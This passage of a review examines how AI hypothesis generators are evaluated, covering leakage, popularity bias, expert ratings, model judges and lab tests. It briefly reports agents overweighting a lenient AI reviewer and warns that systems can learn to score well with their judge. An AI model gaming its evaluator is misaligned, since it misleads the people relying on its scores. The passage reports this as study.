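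Moreau's 2023 argument rested on examples, but Moreau, Hardiman and colleagues (2024), in *Mining impactful discoveries from the biomedical literature*, measured the problem and tried a repair. They reasoned that a real discovery should lead to a surge of papers about the link. For each pair of concepts in MEDLINE, they calculated how strongly the two were associated each year, using

P(A given B) × P(B given A),

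averaged over five years. A pair counted as a discovery if this figure made an exceptional jump from one year to the next. For comparison, they took an equal number of the most frequently mentioned pairs, without requiring a surge. One of the researchers then labelled 400 pairs as discoveries, non-discoveries or unclear cases, without knowing which list each had come from. The table leaves out the unclear ones.

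| Pairs examined | Discoveries among pairs with a surge | Discoveries among frequent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random pairs from each list | 35 of 79 (44%) | 20 of 67 (30%) |
| Top 100 pairs from each list | 31 of 81 (38%) | 15 of 84 (18%) |

Most of the frequent pairs were not discoveries, which supports Moreau's criticism. The repair helps, although the difference between the random samples could be due to chance. More than half of the clearly labelled pairs with a surge were still not discoveries, and Moreau and colleagues call the remaining noise disappointing. Both lists excluded pairs with fewer than 100 papers, so the figures may not hold for rarer links.

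The repair also takes time. In the papers on diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, the first surge came an average of 7.6 years after the first shared mention. An evaluator who wants to test a recent language model only on papers published after its training cannot wait that long.

Human labels can also be unreliable. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had two people independently judge what later astronomy papers had done with a set of research questions, such as answering or ignoring them. Their agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A hand-labelled gold standard should be reported with an agreement score, because disagreement between labellers can easily exceed the difference between two systems.

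### Discoveries that are real but trivial

A link can be true and new but still hardly worth predicting. If a drug blocks one protein, a paper showing that it also blocks a closely related protein adds a correct pair to the gold standard. A system could look impressive by predicting hundreds of such pairs.

Tyagin and Safro (2024), in *Dyport*, try to give more weight to the links that matter. They start with links from curated databases and keep those whose two terms also appear together in a MEDLINE abstract. The abstract supplies a date. They then rank each link on six measures:

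- how much it helps a model predict the links that appear the following year;
- how many of the shortest routes between other concepts in the network pass through it;
- how much the relative standing of its two concepts in the network changes afterwards;
- how little the neighbourhoods of the two concepts overlapped before the discovery;
- how many papers mention it;
- how often other papers cite those papers.

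A link's importance is the average of its six percentile ranks. For example, a link at the 90th percentile for mentions and citations and the 30th on the other four measures has an importance of (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.5.

Tyagin and Safro trained several systems on literature from before 2016, tested them on links that appeared in 2016, and measured the links' importance as of 2022. The important links were generally harder to predict, and the gap was especially large for some of the better systems. An average over all links therefore overstates how well a system predicts the ones users most want.

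They also compared three gold standards using AGATHA, a system they had helped to build. Its area under the curve was 0.886 on links that a program had extracted from text, 0.715 on the Dyport links, and 0.579 on database links that never appeared in an abstract. For pairs of genes, the area fell from 0.858 on text-mined links to 0.612 on Dyport, but for pairs of organic chemicals it rose slightly, from 0.905 to 0.922. A score based on text mining therefore deserves much more suspicion when the goal is to find new links between genes than when it is to find links between chemicals.

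Dyport's importance measure is debatable. Its components are almost unrelated, with no correlation above 0.17 except the 0.48 between mentions and citations, so their average may not correspond to anything a scientist would call importance. Reporting results for each component separately would be more informative, particularly for the overlap of neighbourhoods, which comes closest to measuring how obvious a link was. Dyport also has to discard links that the abstracts don't mention, and measuring a link's later influence takes years.

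### True hypotheses that nobody tested

Suppose a system proposes 100 hypotheses, and ten years later researchers have confirmed 12 of them. A time-sliced test would give a precision of 12%. But some of the other 88 failed a test, and researchers never tested the rest. If researchers tested a share s of the 100 hypotheses, chose them independently of whether they were true, and always got the right answer, the estimated number of true hypotheses is 12/s.

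| Share tested | Confirmed | Refuted | Untested | Estimated true hypotheses among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 8 | 80 | 60 |
| 30% | 12 | 18 | 70 | 40 |
| 60% | 12 | 48 | 40 | 20 |

An excellent system and a fairly ordinary one can have the same reported precision. The number of refuted hypotheses matters as much to a funder as the number confirmed, but most time-sliced tests do not count refutations.

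Independence is doubtful because scientists try to choose hypotheses that will work. In the middle row, if the 30 tested hypotheses were the most promising, perhaps only 10% of the 70 untested ones are true. The total would then be 19 true hypotheses (12 tested and 7 untested) instead of 40. The bias can also go the other way, since researchers may choose cheap tests over important ones and leave true ideas about rare diseases untested. Without any assumption about how they chose, the 30 tests show only that between 12 and 82 of the hypotheses are true.

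Unpublished failures make the estimate worse. If researchers tested 60 hypotheses but never published 30 of the 48 failures, the evaluator would see 12 successes and 18 failures. The data would match the middle row, and the estimate would be 40 when it should be 20. The assumption that tests are always accurate is also wrong, because researchers later reverse some published findings.

Even careful tests can count a hypothesis as a failure too early. In the THBKG data, Siu and colleagues counted a pair as a success if it reached a Phase III trial, the large late-stage kind, within three years of its first Phase II trial. The success rate was 22.76% in the training data but 9.29% in the later test data, partly because some of the newer pairs had not yet had their full three years. In the test of language models, a target that entered its first trial one year after the date in question could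 count as a wrong answer.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by giving every hypothesis the same follow-up time and classifying each as confirmed, refuted or untested. The evaluator then has to discard the most recent hypotheses and search trial registries for failures that never reached a journal. Researchers' choices about what to test still bias the results. Only testing a random sample of the hypotheses would remove that bias, and this requires new experiments.

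### Predicting what scientists will study

A hypothesis counts as correct in a time-sliced test only if somebody studies it. Its chance of counting is roughly

P(studied by the deadline) × P(true).

A familiar idea might have a 90% chance of being studied and a 20% chance of being true, while a strange one has a 5% chance of being studied and a 60% chance of being true. If an idea counts as correct only when it is both studied and true, the familiar idea has an 18% chance of counting as correct and the strange one has a 3% chance, even though the strange one is three times as likely to be true. If the gold standard consists of shared mentions, truth doesn't affect the score, and a system does best by predicting what people will write about.

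In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) could use a small set of each human gene's chemical, physical and biological properties to predict how many papers had been published on it. They concluded that the amount of research on a gene was more closely related to how easy its properties had made it to study in the 1980s and 1990s than to its importance for disease. A program could therefore score well on tests that use past research by learning to favour well-studied genes, even if it had learned nothing about what causes a disease.

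In the drug-target test, counting a target's past trials gave an area under the curve of 0.754, close to the 0.768 the best model scored once the leaked evidence was removed. The models may have reached their scores by sounder reasoning, but they ranked targets only slightly better than a program that only counts. The THBKG study has a related weakness. Its graph-based methods beat simpler ones overall, but they showed no clear advantage on the 170 pairs whose target had never been in a Phase II trial, and a discovery programme would most want help with new targets.

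Random questions also do well on these tests. Mao generated astronomy questions from simple templates, and later papers engaged with 73% of them, compared with 96% of questions from a language model. But later papers answered the model's questions about as rarely as the random ones. The model's higher engagement rate seems to reflect skill at choosing topics that astronomers would discuss, rather than foresight.

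In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans (2023) deliberately used the predictability of researchers' choices to forecast discoveries. They built a network linking researchers to the materials, drugs and diseases in their papers. When the same people or their co-authors have worked on both a drug and a disease, someone is well placed to connect the two. Adding the network improved predictions of later discoveries by up to 400% over methods that used only the content of papers. Who studies fish oil has no bearing on whether it helps Raynaud's patients, so such a large improvement suggests that tests on the past largely reward predicting where researchers will look.

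Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to look for "alien" hypotheses, which are scientifically plausible but far from anyone's expertise. Such hypotheses would score very badly in a time-sliced test, because the method selects ideas that are unlikely to appear in anyone's next paper. Sourati and Evans had to judge their promise in other ways, such as calculations from physical theory. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis was of this kind. Without his article, a test with a 1985 cut-off might have counted it as an error for years.

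The simplest repair is to run a popularity baseline, such as a count of earlier papers or trials, on the same test. A better one is to compare each true link with false links whose terms are equally well studied, so that popularity gives no advantage. Fish oil would then be compared with other common supplements rather than obscure chemicals. The matching leaves fewer usable cases, and it doesn't correct the score of a true idea that nobody has studied.

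Some repairs for the earlier problems make this one worse. Requiring a surge of papers removes accidental pairs, but it also removes neglected discoveries. Two of Dyport's six measures are mentions and citations. Yang and colleagues ranked the candidate questions for their diabetes test by the journal's impact factor, which measures how often its papers are cited. This ranking probably favours fashionable topics too. An evaluator looking for original ideas may do better with a noisier gold standard that includes obscure findings.

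### BioDisco's two tests

The tests of *BioDisco*, the team of agents that proposes biomedical hypotheses, show how hard it is to avoid all these faults at once. The first test used 134 topics from papers published in August 2023. The model's training data ended in September 2021, and the agents could search PubMed only up to December 2022, so leakage is unlikely. A program measured how similar BioDisco's hypotheses were to the published ones. The median similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on unrelated topics.

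This comparison is weak because the agents knew the topic. Two hypotheses about fish oil and Raynaud's will share most of their vocabulary even if one predicts fewer attacks and the other predicts more. A wrong hypothesis on the same topic would have been a better control.

The second test was of the direction of a relation, positive or negative, which is much easier to score. BioDisco received 300 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene, and a classifier labeled the direction that its hypothesis implied for each pair. The result was correct for 90% of chemical-gene pairs, 82% of disease-gene pairs, and 83% of gene-gene pairs. The test left out pairs with no relation, so it did not measure how often BioDisco would propose a link that does not exist.

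Leakage is a serious possibility here. The pairs came from a benchmark in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (2025), which used relations reported by several papers with PubMed numbers of 38,200,000 or higher. It describes these papers as published after 2024, but PubMed reached that number around January 2024. BioDisco's model had training data up to June 2024, and its agents could search PubMed up to December 2024, so many of the answers may have been in the training data or search results. A rerun with a model trained before 2024 and the search limited to papers published through 2023 would show how much leakage affected the results.

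*BioDisco* acknowledges that its evaluation may be vulnerable to leakage, and that a temporal test treats a discovery as valuable only if a system could have predicted it. A hypothesis can be useful even if an experiment later disproves it. The paper even calls agreement with later discoveries a poor proxy for a system's quality. That is a fair warning about the 82% to 90% figures, but a score from a clean test would still be better evidence than a system's ratings of its own hypotheses.

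### How to read a reported score

Someone who sees a time-sliced score in a paper or a sales presentation can check most of these problems in an afternoon:

1. Write down the model's release date, the latest date its search could reach, the version of every database it used, and the date of the earliest test paper. If any of the first three is later than the last, the score may include leaked answers.
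2. Read 50 random items from the gold standard and count how many are real discoveries. If 15 are, the true share is probably between 19% and 44%.
3. Find out whether the system had to find the pairs of terms itself or only say how two given terms are related.
4. Check how the evaluators chose the wrong answers and what share of the pool was correct. Obscure wrong answers or an even mix of right and wrong will make a system look better than it would in use.
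5. Look for a popularity baseline on the same test. If a count of earlier papers scores 0.75 and the system scores 0.77, most of the score needs no new insight to explain it.
6. Ask how many of the "errors" failed a test and how many never had one. If nobody knows, the precision is no guide to the share of hypotheses that are true.
7. Ask for separate results on little-studied genes and diseases. A system that does well only on famous ones may still help a busy reader, but it is a poor choice for finding neglected ideas.
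8. Check the number of cases and how many versions of the system the developers tried. A small lead after many attempts is probably luck.

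## Asking experts and models to rate hypotheses

Tests on the past depend on later papers, which don't yet exist for a hypothesis proposed this week. The quickest check still available is to ask an expert in the field. In 2010 Cohen and colleagues recorded more than six hours of medical scientists using their literature-based discovery program, and reported that it produced surprising and interesting associations in the scientists' own areas. A funder would also want to know whether the associations that experts find interesting are true more often than the rest. The *predictive validity* of an early score is how well it tracks the ground truth. Researchers have collected far more ratings than they have checked against the ground truth.

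### Designing a rating study

A sound study takes some care to set up, but none of the steps is difficult:

1. *Hide the source.* Some raters mark AI work down and others are too impressed by it, so no rater should know which hypotheses came from a machine.
2. *Match the style.* Put every hypothesis into the same template at a similar length, and check that the rewriting has not changed the content. Then ask a few people to guess the sources. If they do much better than chance, the disguise has failed.
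3. *Include human hypotheses on the same topics.* An average of 6 out of 10 means little by itself, since some raters never go above 7.
4. *Include decoys with known answers, some true and some false.* The best ones come from finished studies that nobody has published yet, because the raters cannot have heard the result. A few deliberate blunders, such as a lethal dose, show who is reading carefully.
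5. *Rate novelty, plausibility, importance and testability separately.* A strange but important idea and a safe but dull one can easily get the same overall score.
6. *Ask for a probability.* Nobody can later mark "plausibility: 7" right or wrong. The chance that a trial with at least 300 patients will find at least 25% fewer Raynaud's attacks is a forecast that a Brier score can grade.
7. *Give each hypothesis to several raters who do not confer,* and report how well they agree.

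*Data-Driven Hypothesis Generation in Clinical Research* (Jing, Cimino and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale that clinical researchers can use to rate hypotheses. The short version covers significance, validity and feasibility, and the long version adds novelty, clarity, testability, ethics and other qualities. Seven experts used the short version to rate hypotheses from clinical researchers, some of whom had worked with a new tool for exploring data. The tool's users took less time per hypothesis (258 seconds instead of 379), but their hypotheses received lower combined ratings, mainly because of lower feasibility ratings.

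Decoys are the only part of the design that measures accuracy, and a study needs many of them. If a panel sorts 14 of 20 decoys correctly, its measured accuracy is 70%, but its true accuracy could be from about 48% to 85%. If it sorts 70 of 100 correctly, the range narrows to 60% to 78%.

### What averaging can fix

Suppose that, on the available evidence, a hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true. Everyone in the field has read the same enthusiastic review article, which raises their estimates by 30 points. Each rater also makes an individual error with a standard deviation of 20 points, unrelated to anyone else's. The average of n raters will then centre on 50%, and its typical (root-mean-square) error will be

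√(30² + 20²/n).

| Number of raters | Spread of the average from individual errors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 36 points |
| 4 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 16 | 5 points | 30 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 30 points |

Because raters share a bias, the average of a hundred ratings is almost as wrong as a single rating, but it looks far more certain. If the bias raised every hypothesis's score by the same amount, it would not change the ranking and would mislead only a funder deciding whether any of the hypotheses deserves money. But a bias toward fashionable genes or well-written proposals raises some scores more than others, so it changes the ranking too.

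Agreement between raters measures the individual errors. If the scores of two raters correlate at r, the average of n raters will correlate with the average of another n at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between raters is r = 0.2, the reliability of their average rating is 0.5 with four raters and 0.8 with 16. High agreement does not rule out a shared bias, because raters who make the same mistake also agree.

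A statistical model can correct for some differences between raters. Nine experts in immunology and cardiovascular medicine rated hypotheses from *BioDisco*, and the analysis treated each rating as the sum of the criterion's usual score, the rater's leniency, and the hypothesis's quality. This helps when different people rate different hypotheses, because a hypothesis isn't penalized for being assigned to a harsh rater. But if all nine experts were too lenient, the model could not detect it. The experts judged the hypotheses more novel after BioDisco had refined them, but not clearly easier to verify.

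### Ratings before anyone has results

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) followed much of this design in a machine learning study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked 49 researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models, and matched each idea with an AI idea on the same topic from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a third set, a researcher picked 49 ideas by hand from the agent's output. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and in a small check, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing the ideas' sources.

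On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, and the difference was statistically significant in three tests. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance.

The result is valid for ratings, but the comparison favoured the AI. Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which makes it roughly typical. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, about 200 of them distinct, and submitted those it ranked highest. Its proposals were also longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902, which may have made them look more thorough.

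The reviewers did not agree much either. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether the ideas one group placed in its best and worst quarters got the same verdicts from the other group. They did 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure gives 66% for reviewers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, who were judging finished papers. The overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and barely with feasibility (0.10), so a funder who chose ideas by overall score would mainly be choosing the ones reviewers found exciting.

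Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, collected ratings from more senior scientists, 110 group leaders in many fields at the Max Planck Society in Germany. Their system used GPT-4 to write personalised proposals for collaborations between two researchers, and the group leaders rated 4,451 of them for interest on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean was 2.40 and the most common rating was 1, but 24.9% of the ideas got a 4 or 5, which is a respectable share for a system that can write thousands of proposals overnight.

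Gu and Krenn later added a small blind comparison with human ideas. Seven doctoral students wrote the human ideas, with ten minutes for each and no internet access. Six group leaders rated the students' ideas 2.47 on average, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4's ideas and 2.58 for those of the much newer GPT-5.2. These differences are within the margin of error. Either GPT-5.2's ideas are no better than GPT-4's for these group leaders, or a single question about interest is too imprecise to detect the improvement.

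Raters' interest also fell as the proposed collaborator's field got further from their own. Gu and Krenn cannot tell whether the raters disliked interdisciplinary work or just preferred topics close to their own. Either preference would lower the ratings of a hypothesis that joins distant fields, as Swanson's did.

### When the results come in

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ratings of the machine-learning ideas held up after researchers carried them out. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from people, to researchers who had not written them. Each researcher had three months and spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

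| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended up slightly behind, although this difference could be due to chance because there were so few ideas. Scores did fall significantly more for AI ideas than for human ones on all four measures.

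Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had an average initial effectiveness score of 6.00, about half a point above the average for the full sets of AI ideas, while the 19 human ideas started about 0.3 below the average for all the human ideas. If those gaps were pure chance, they would explain up to 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ones, leaving at least one point that needs another explanation.

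The reviewers' comments suggest why proposals and finished papers were rated differently. People who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and wrote that the idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that many methods barely beat a simple alternative, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs that the earlier reviewers had overlooked. A few AI proposals also gained credit for ambitious plans that the researchers later replaced. For example, they used cheap automatic scoring instead of recruiting native speakers of many languages to judge a model's answers. The conclusions held when the researchers left out the six ideas changed in this way.

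For someone choosing between ideas, it matters more whether the ones reviewers liked at first did well later, and there was little sign that they did. The correlation between early and late overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, and across all four measures it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. These estimates are rough. With 24 ideas, the correlation of 0.17 for the effectiveness of AI ideas is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers would also hide part of any real relationship. The early ratings may therefore have had some value, but they were clearly not a close guide to how ideas did later.

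The final score in this study was also a rating, of a four-page paper, and all the ideas concerned prompting. The equivalent in biomedicine would be to run 43 laboratory or clinical projects and wait years for some of them. The sizes of the drops probably don't carry over to biomedicine, because they depend on how easily a prompting trick fails. But biomedical raters would very likely also assume success, since a proposal to treat Raynaud's with fish oil reads best to someone who imagines the trial going well. They would very likely also give credit for unrealistic plans, such as recruiting 2,000 patients with a rare disease, as the raters in this study did for plans that relied on the native speakers.

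#### Cancer researchers and five failed replications

In biomedicine, the evidence comes from forecasts about published work. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to forecast the results of six mouse experiments that a large project was repeating. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as in the original. Results from five of the repeats were available by the time of the analysis, and none met either criterion.

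The mean Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Only about a fifth of the experts beat 0.25. More confident forecasters were less accurate about statistical significance. Researchers also did somewhat worse on the studies closest to their own specialty, with a mean Brier score for significance of 0.61, compared with 0.52 on other studies, though the difference was borderline. Researchers with a stronger citation record did better.

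The 138 experts gave an average estimate of 75%, and asking another thousand would hardly have changed it, because the experts shared a bias. If each study had had a 75% chance of success, five independent studies would all have failed only about once in 1,000 times.

However, because all five results went the same way, they can't show whether a forecaster was skilled or just pessimistic. Someone who knew nothing about cancer and answered 10% every time would have scored 0.01. Critics also disputed whether the repeats had followed the original methods closely enough, and considered two of them uninterpretable. Forecasters have done better in the social and behavioural sciences, where people's pooled judgements predict replication quite well, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. The cancer result is therefore a good reason to test a panel before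 trusting it, but a weaker reason to assume that every panel is useless.

#### Judges who had already done the research

In the studies so far, the raters had about half an hour per idea and no special knowledge of the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used judges who had spent months on the same question. The team took two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a conference. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

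The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so this design fails the first step of a sound rating study. Kirgis and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that the papers were unambiguously poor. The specific complaints support their argument. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal could work, which would be a bad inference in a human's paper too.

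Both authors also said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Someone rating only those hypotheses would probably have approved of them. The agents then dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The idea and the work done on it again differed in quality, and the low scores are not evidence that the abandoned hypotheses were false.

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, which was reasonable. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, but the agents completed all the engineering. These forecasters were too pessimistic about a new technology, whereas the cancer researchers had been too hopeful, so an evaluator cannot correct expert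 forecasts by always subtracting 20 points.

### Models that predict results

Language models have beaten experts at some kinds of forecasting. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from 200 recent *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts. They wrote a second version of each abstract with a changed result, such as a reversed effect, and test-takers had to pick the original. For the models, they calculated how well each model predicted the text of both versions and counted the better-predicted one as its choice, rather than asking for a written answer.

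The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about an item reached only 66.2%. Both groups were more accurate when they were more confident. Some of the models had just 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a new model would probably score higher.

Two checks make it less likely that the models relied on memorisation or a simple trick. The models showed no sign of having memorised the abstracts, and they did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were also using the background and methods. But scientists write the background after they know the result, and tend to make the result seem natural. A real forecast has to start from a plan written before anyone knows the result.

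*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excel at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. This suggests that evaluators can trust them most on studies that resemble many earlier ones. Funders often most want help with hypotheses that join two unconnected fields, but these have few close precedents.

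Language models quickly became better at predicting results in behavioural science. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts by models and experts with the effects later measured in a large experiment on emotions and gender. The correlation was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. A poor result from an old model is therefore weak evidence about a current one. GPT-6 Sol's forecasts in *BioStudyBench* suggest that newer models can also predict results in biomedicine, at least where an effect exists.

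#### Do models make the same mistakes?

BrainBench suggests that different models make related errors, which limits how much an evaluator gains by averaging their ratings. Luo and colleagues compared which items different test-takers found hard. The correlation was 0.75 between one model and another, but only 0.15 between models and people.

When the errors of n raters correlate at ρ, averaging them is worth about as much as averaging

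n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. If models' errors correlated at 0.75, ten models would be worth 1.3 independent ones, and adding more would hardly help. (Difficulty and error are not quite the same thing, so this is only a rough guide.) Asking three companies' models and finding that they agree is much weaker support than it sounds, since all three have probably read the same papers.

The low correlation with people is more encouraging, because a model and an expert who fail on different items can correct each other. Some of the difference may be noise, as probably only a few experts judged each abstract. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* describes how to combine the two judgements by giving more weight to whichever is more confident. This requires confidence to track accuracy, and the cancer researchers' confidence would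 have made a combined forecast worse.

### Models that judge ideas

Judging an idea is a different task from predicting a result, and model judges are usually tested on whether they agree with human raters. Models from 2024 did not agree with the human raters on Si and colleagues' ideas. Five automatic judges separated the best-rated quarter of the ideas from the worst with accuracies between 43.3% and 53.3%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 60 ideas, where guessing would usually score between about 37% and 63%, so the ranking of the judges is not meaningful. The human figure of 56.1% is hardly different either.

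Agreement with human reviewers is also a questionable goal for a model that rates hypotheses. If the reviewers' first impressions barely predicted the later results, a model that copied them perfectly would be no better at picking ideas. Si and colleagues also note that an AI reviewer may be more consistent than people because it relies on some irrelevant feature every time. In that case, averaging its ratings would make it look reliable even though its judgment was poor.

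#### Tournaments

Many systems compare hypotheses in pairs, since models seem to be better at saying which of two is stronger than at giving a score. Co-Scientist uses Elo ratings, according to *BioDisco*. In this method, which comes from chess, every hypothesis starts with the same rating. If two hypotheses have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

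The judge picks a winner from each pair of hypotheses, and the loser's points go to the winner, with more points transferred if the win was unexpected. After many rounds, the judge's favourites rank highest.

The BioDisco team prefers the *Bradley–Terry model*, which fits all the comparisons at once. If βᵢ is the strength of hypothesis i, then

log odds that i beats j = α + βᵢ − βⱼ,

where α measures the advantage of being shown first. Elo ratings come with no margin of error, whereas this model supplies one, so a user can see whether first place is really different from fifth. It also corrects for a judge that favours whatever it reads first.

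Adding comparison rounds, like adding raters, makes judgments less random but doesn't correct a judge's biases. Gu and Krenn ran up to 45,000 comparisons over 2,996 ideas, or about 30 per idea, with GPT-4o as the judge. The final ranking predicted which ideas the group leaders would find highly interesting with an area under the ROC curve of 0.67. About 46% of the top five ideas were highly interesting, compared with 24% of all ideas in the tournament. The ranking would save a scientist some reading, but it doesn't measure whether the ideas were right.

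A tournament can also look more accurate on one kind of material than on another. Si and colleagues tested their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on pairs of conference submissions rewritten as proposals, and it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The same method scored 53.3% on the new ideas. The model may have remembered some of the conference's decisions, which were probably public before its release, but it had no decisions to remember for the new ideas.

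A tournament rating only compares hypotheses with each other. If a hundred hypotheses are all false, one of them will still win, with a high Elo rating and perhaps a comfortable lead. Co-Scientist ranked the right answer first for Penadés, but a funder would need results from many tournaments, including those where the top answer failed, to know how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

#### Fluent text and self-assessment

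A language model can write up a weak idea well, and a hurried rater may mistake good prose for a good idea. Matching style across sources keeps any one source from gaining an advantage through its writing, but a polished weak idea may still outscore a clumsily written good one from the same system. An evaluator can measure the effect of polish by writing 50 hypotheses in a plain and a polished version, giving each rater one version of each at random, and comparing the average ratings. If polish adds half a point and the leading hypotheses are a quarter of a point apart, their ranking is not very reliable. The same test works on a model judge, and the evaluator can also vary length and order.

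*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with reviews by experts. On BrainBench, models tuned for conversation did worse than the same models without that tuning, so chat models may not be the best forecasters.

A model that judges its own output may also lack the same knowledge it lacked when producing it. One of the agents that Yang and colleagues tested proposed that heavy metals cause diabetic retinopathy. In the evaluation step, it searched the database for that link, found nothing, and counted this as support for the idea's novelty. It also searched for articles connecting the two, again found nothing, and still called the idea plausible from general knowledge. Every step is defensible, but a toxicologist might have doubted the idea for a reason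 that was in neither the database nor the model.

AI agents are sometimes strict when reviewing their own work. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, a copy of the agent that saw only the finished paper reviewed it through fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. An outside AI reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. The self-reviews contained many of the human experts' objections but listed them among minor ones, so the agents added caveats when they should have started again.

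Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether this strict reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything. Including a few good papers would have answered that. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of agents that choose their own topics, has the same gap. AI reviewers judged five AI-written papers favourable or borderline for a workshop and below the standard of a main conference, but the study notes that nobody had calibrated the reviewers against human decisions. The problem becomes much worse when selection or training teaches a system to score well with its judge.

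### Where experts earn their fee

The poor forecasts above were for hypotheses that already seemed reasonable. Experts are probably much better at spotting ones that cannot work. For example, a doctor would reject a hypothesis that required 40 grams of EPA a day, because patients would have to swallow about 120 of the capsules used in the Raynaud's trial. Specialists also know about failed attempts that were never published, such as work on a compound that three laboratories abandoned because they could not dissolve it.

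The machine-learning studies contain milder examples of this. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to show that an idea was less new than it seemed. A researcher who carried out one of the AI ideas had to drop an experiment because the proposed dataset did not exist. Someone else can check these facts in minutes, as in an audit of single statements, and they don't depend on the expert's taste or optimism.

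Experts' record is one reason not to rely on them, and the time they need is another. A review in the 2024 study took 32 minutes on average. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 hypotheses four times each would take more than 2,100 hours, over a year of full-time work for one person, and a generator could produce another 1,000 before the reviews were finished. Experts may also reject an idea because it comes from outside their field or contradicts a belief they have held for 20 years. In 2023, Penadés's team might well have given the right hypothesis a lower rating because of their own assumption about phage tails.

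A funder can get most of the benefit by asking experts for objections before scores. Each objection should name a dose, a paper or a failed experiment, so that a second person can confirm it before the funder drops the hypothesis. In 1986, it would have been worth following up "my patients have taken fish oil for years and still have attacks", but not "this sounds like a health fad". The experts and a model can then each give a probability for the surviving hypotheses, weighted by how well they did on the decoys. If neither beat 50% on the decoys, the funder would do better to choose among the survivors by cost and importance, or by lot.

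## Testing a sample of hypotheses in the laboratory

A funder with a shortlist can pay a laboratory to test it. Within weeks, a test on platelets in a tube could show whether EPA makes them clump less, a question that no panel of experts can settle by discussion. The same test reveals very little about the system that proposed EPA, because even a system that is right one time in fifty will eventually propose something that works. To learn about the system, the laboratory has to test a sample of its proposals, along with some candidates from other sources.

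### Eight hits in twenty

Suppose a system has ranked 1,000 compounds by how likely they are to reduce platelet clumping. A laboratory tests the top 20, and 8 of them work. Several ordinary substances, including aspirin, affect platelets in a tube, so this 40% hit rate doesn't by itself show that the ranking helped. The laboratory therefore draws 20 controls at random from the other 980 compounds and tests them in the same way, and 3 work.

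*Fisher's exact test* calculates how surprising this difference is. The 40 compounds include 11 hits. If the ranking were worthless, any 11 of the 40 would be equally likely to be the hits, and exactly i of them would fall in the top-ranked group with probability

C(20, i) × C(20, 11 − i) / C(40, 11).

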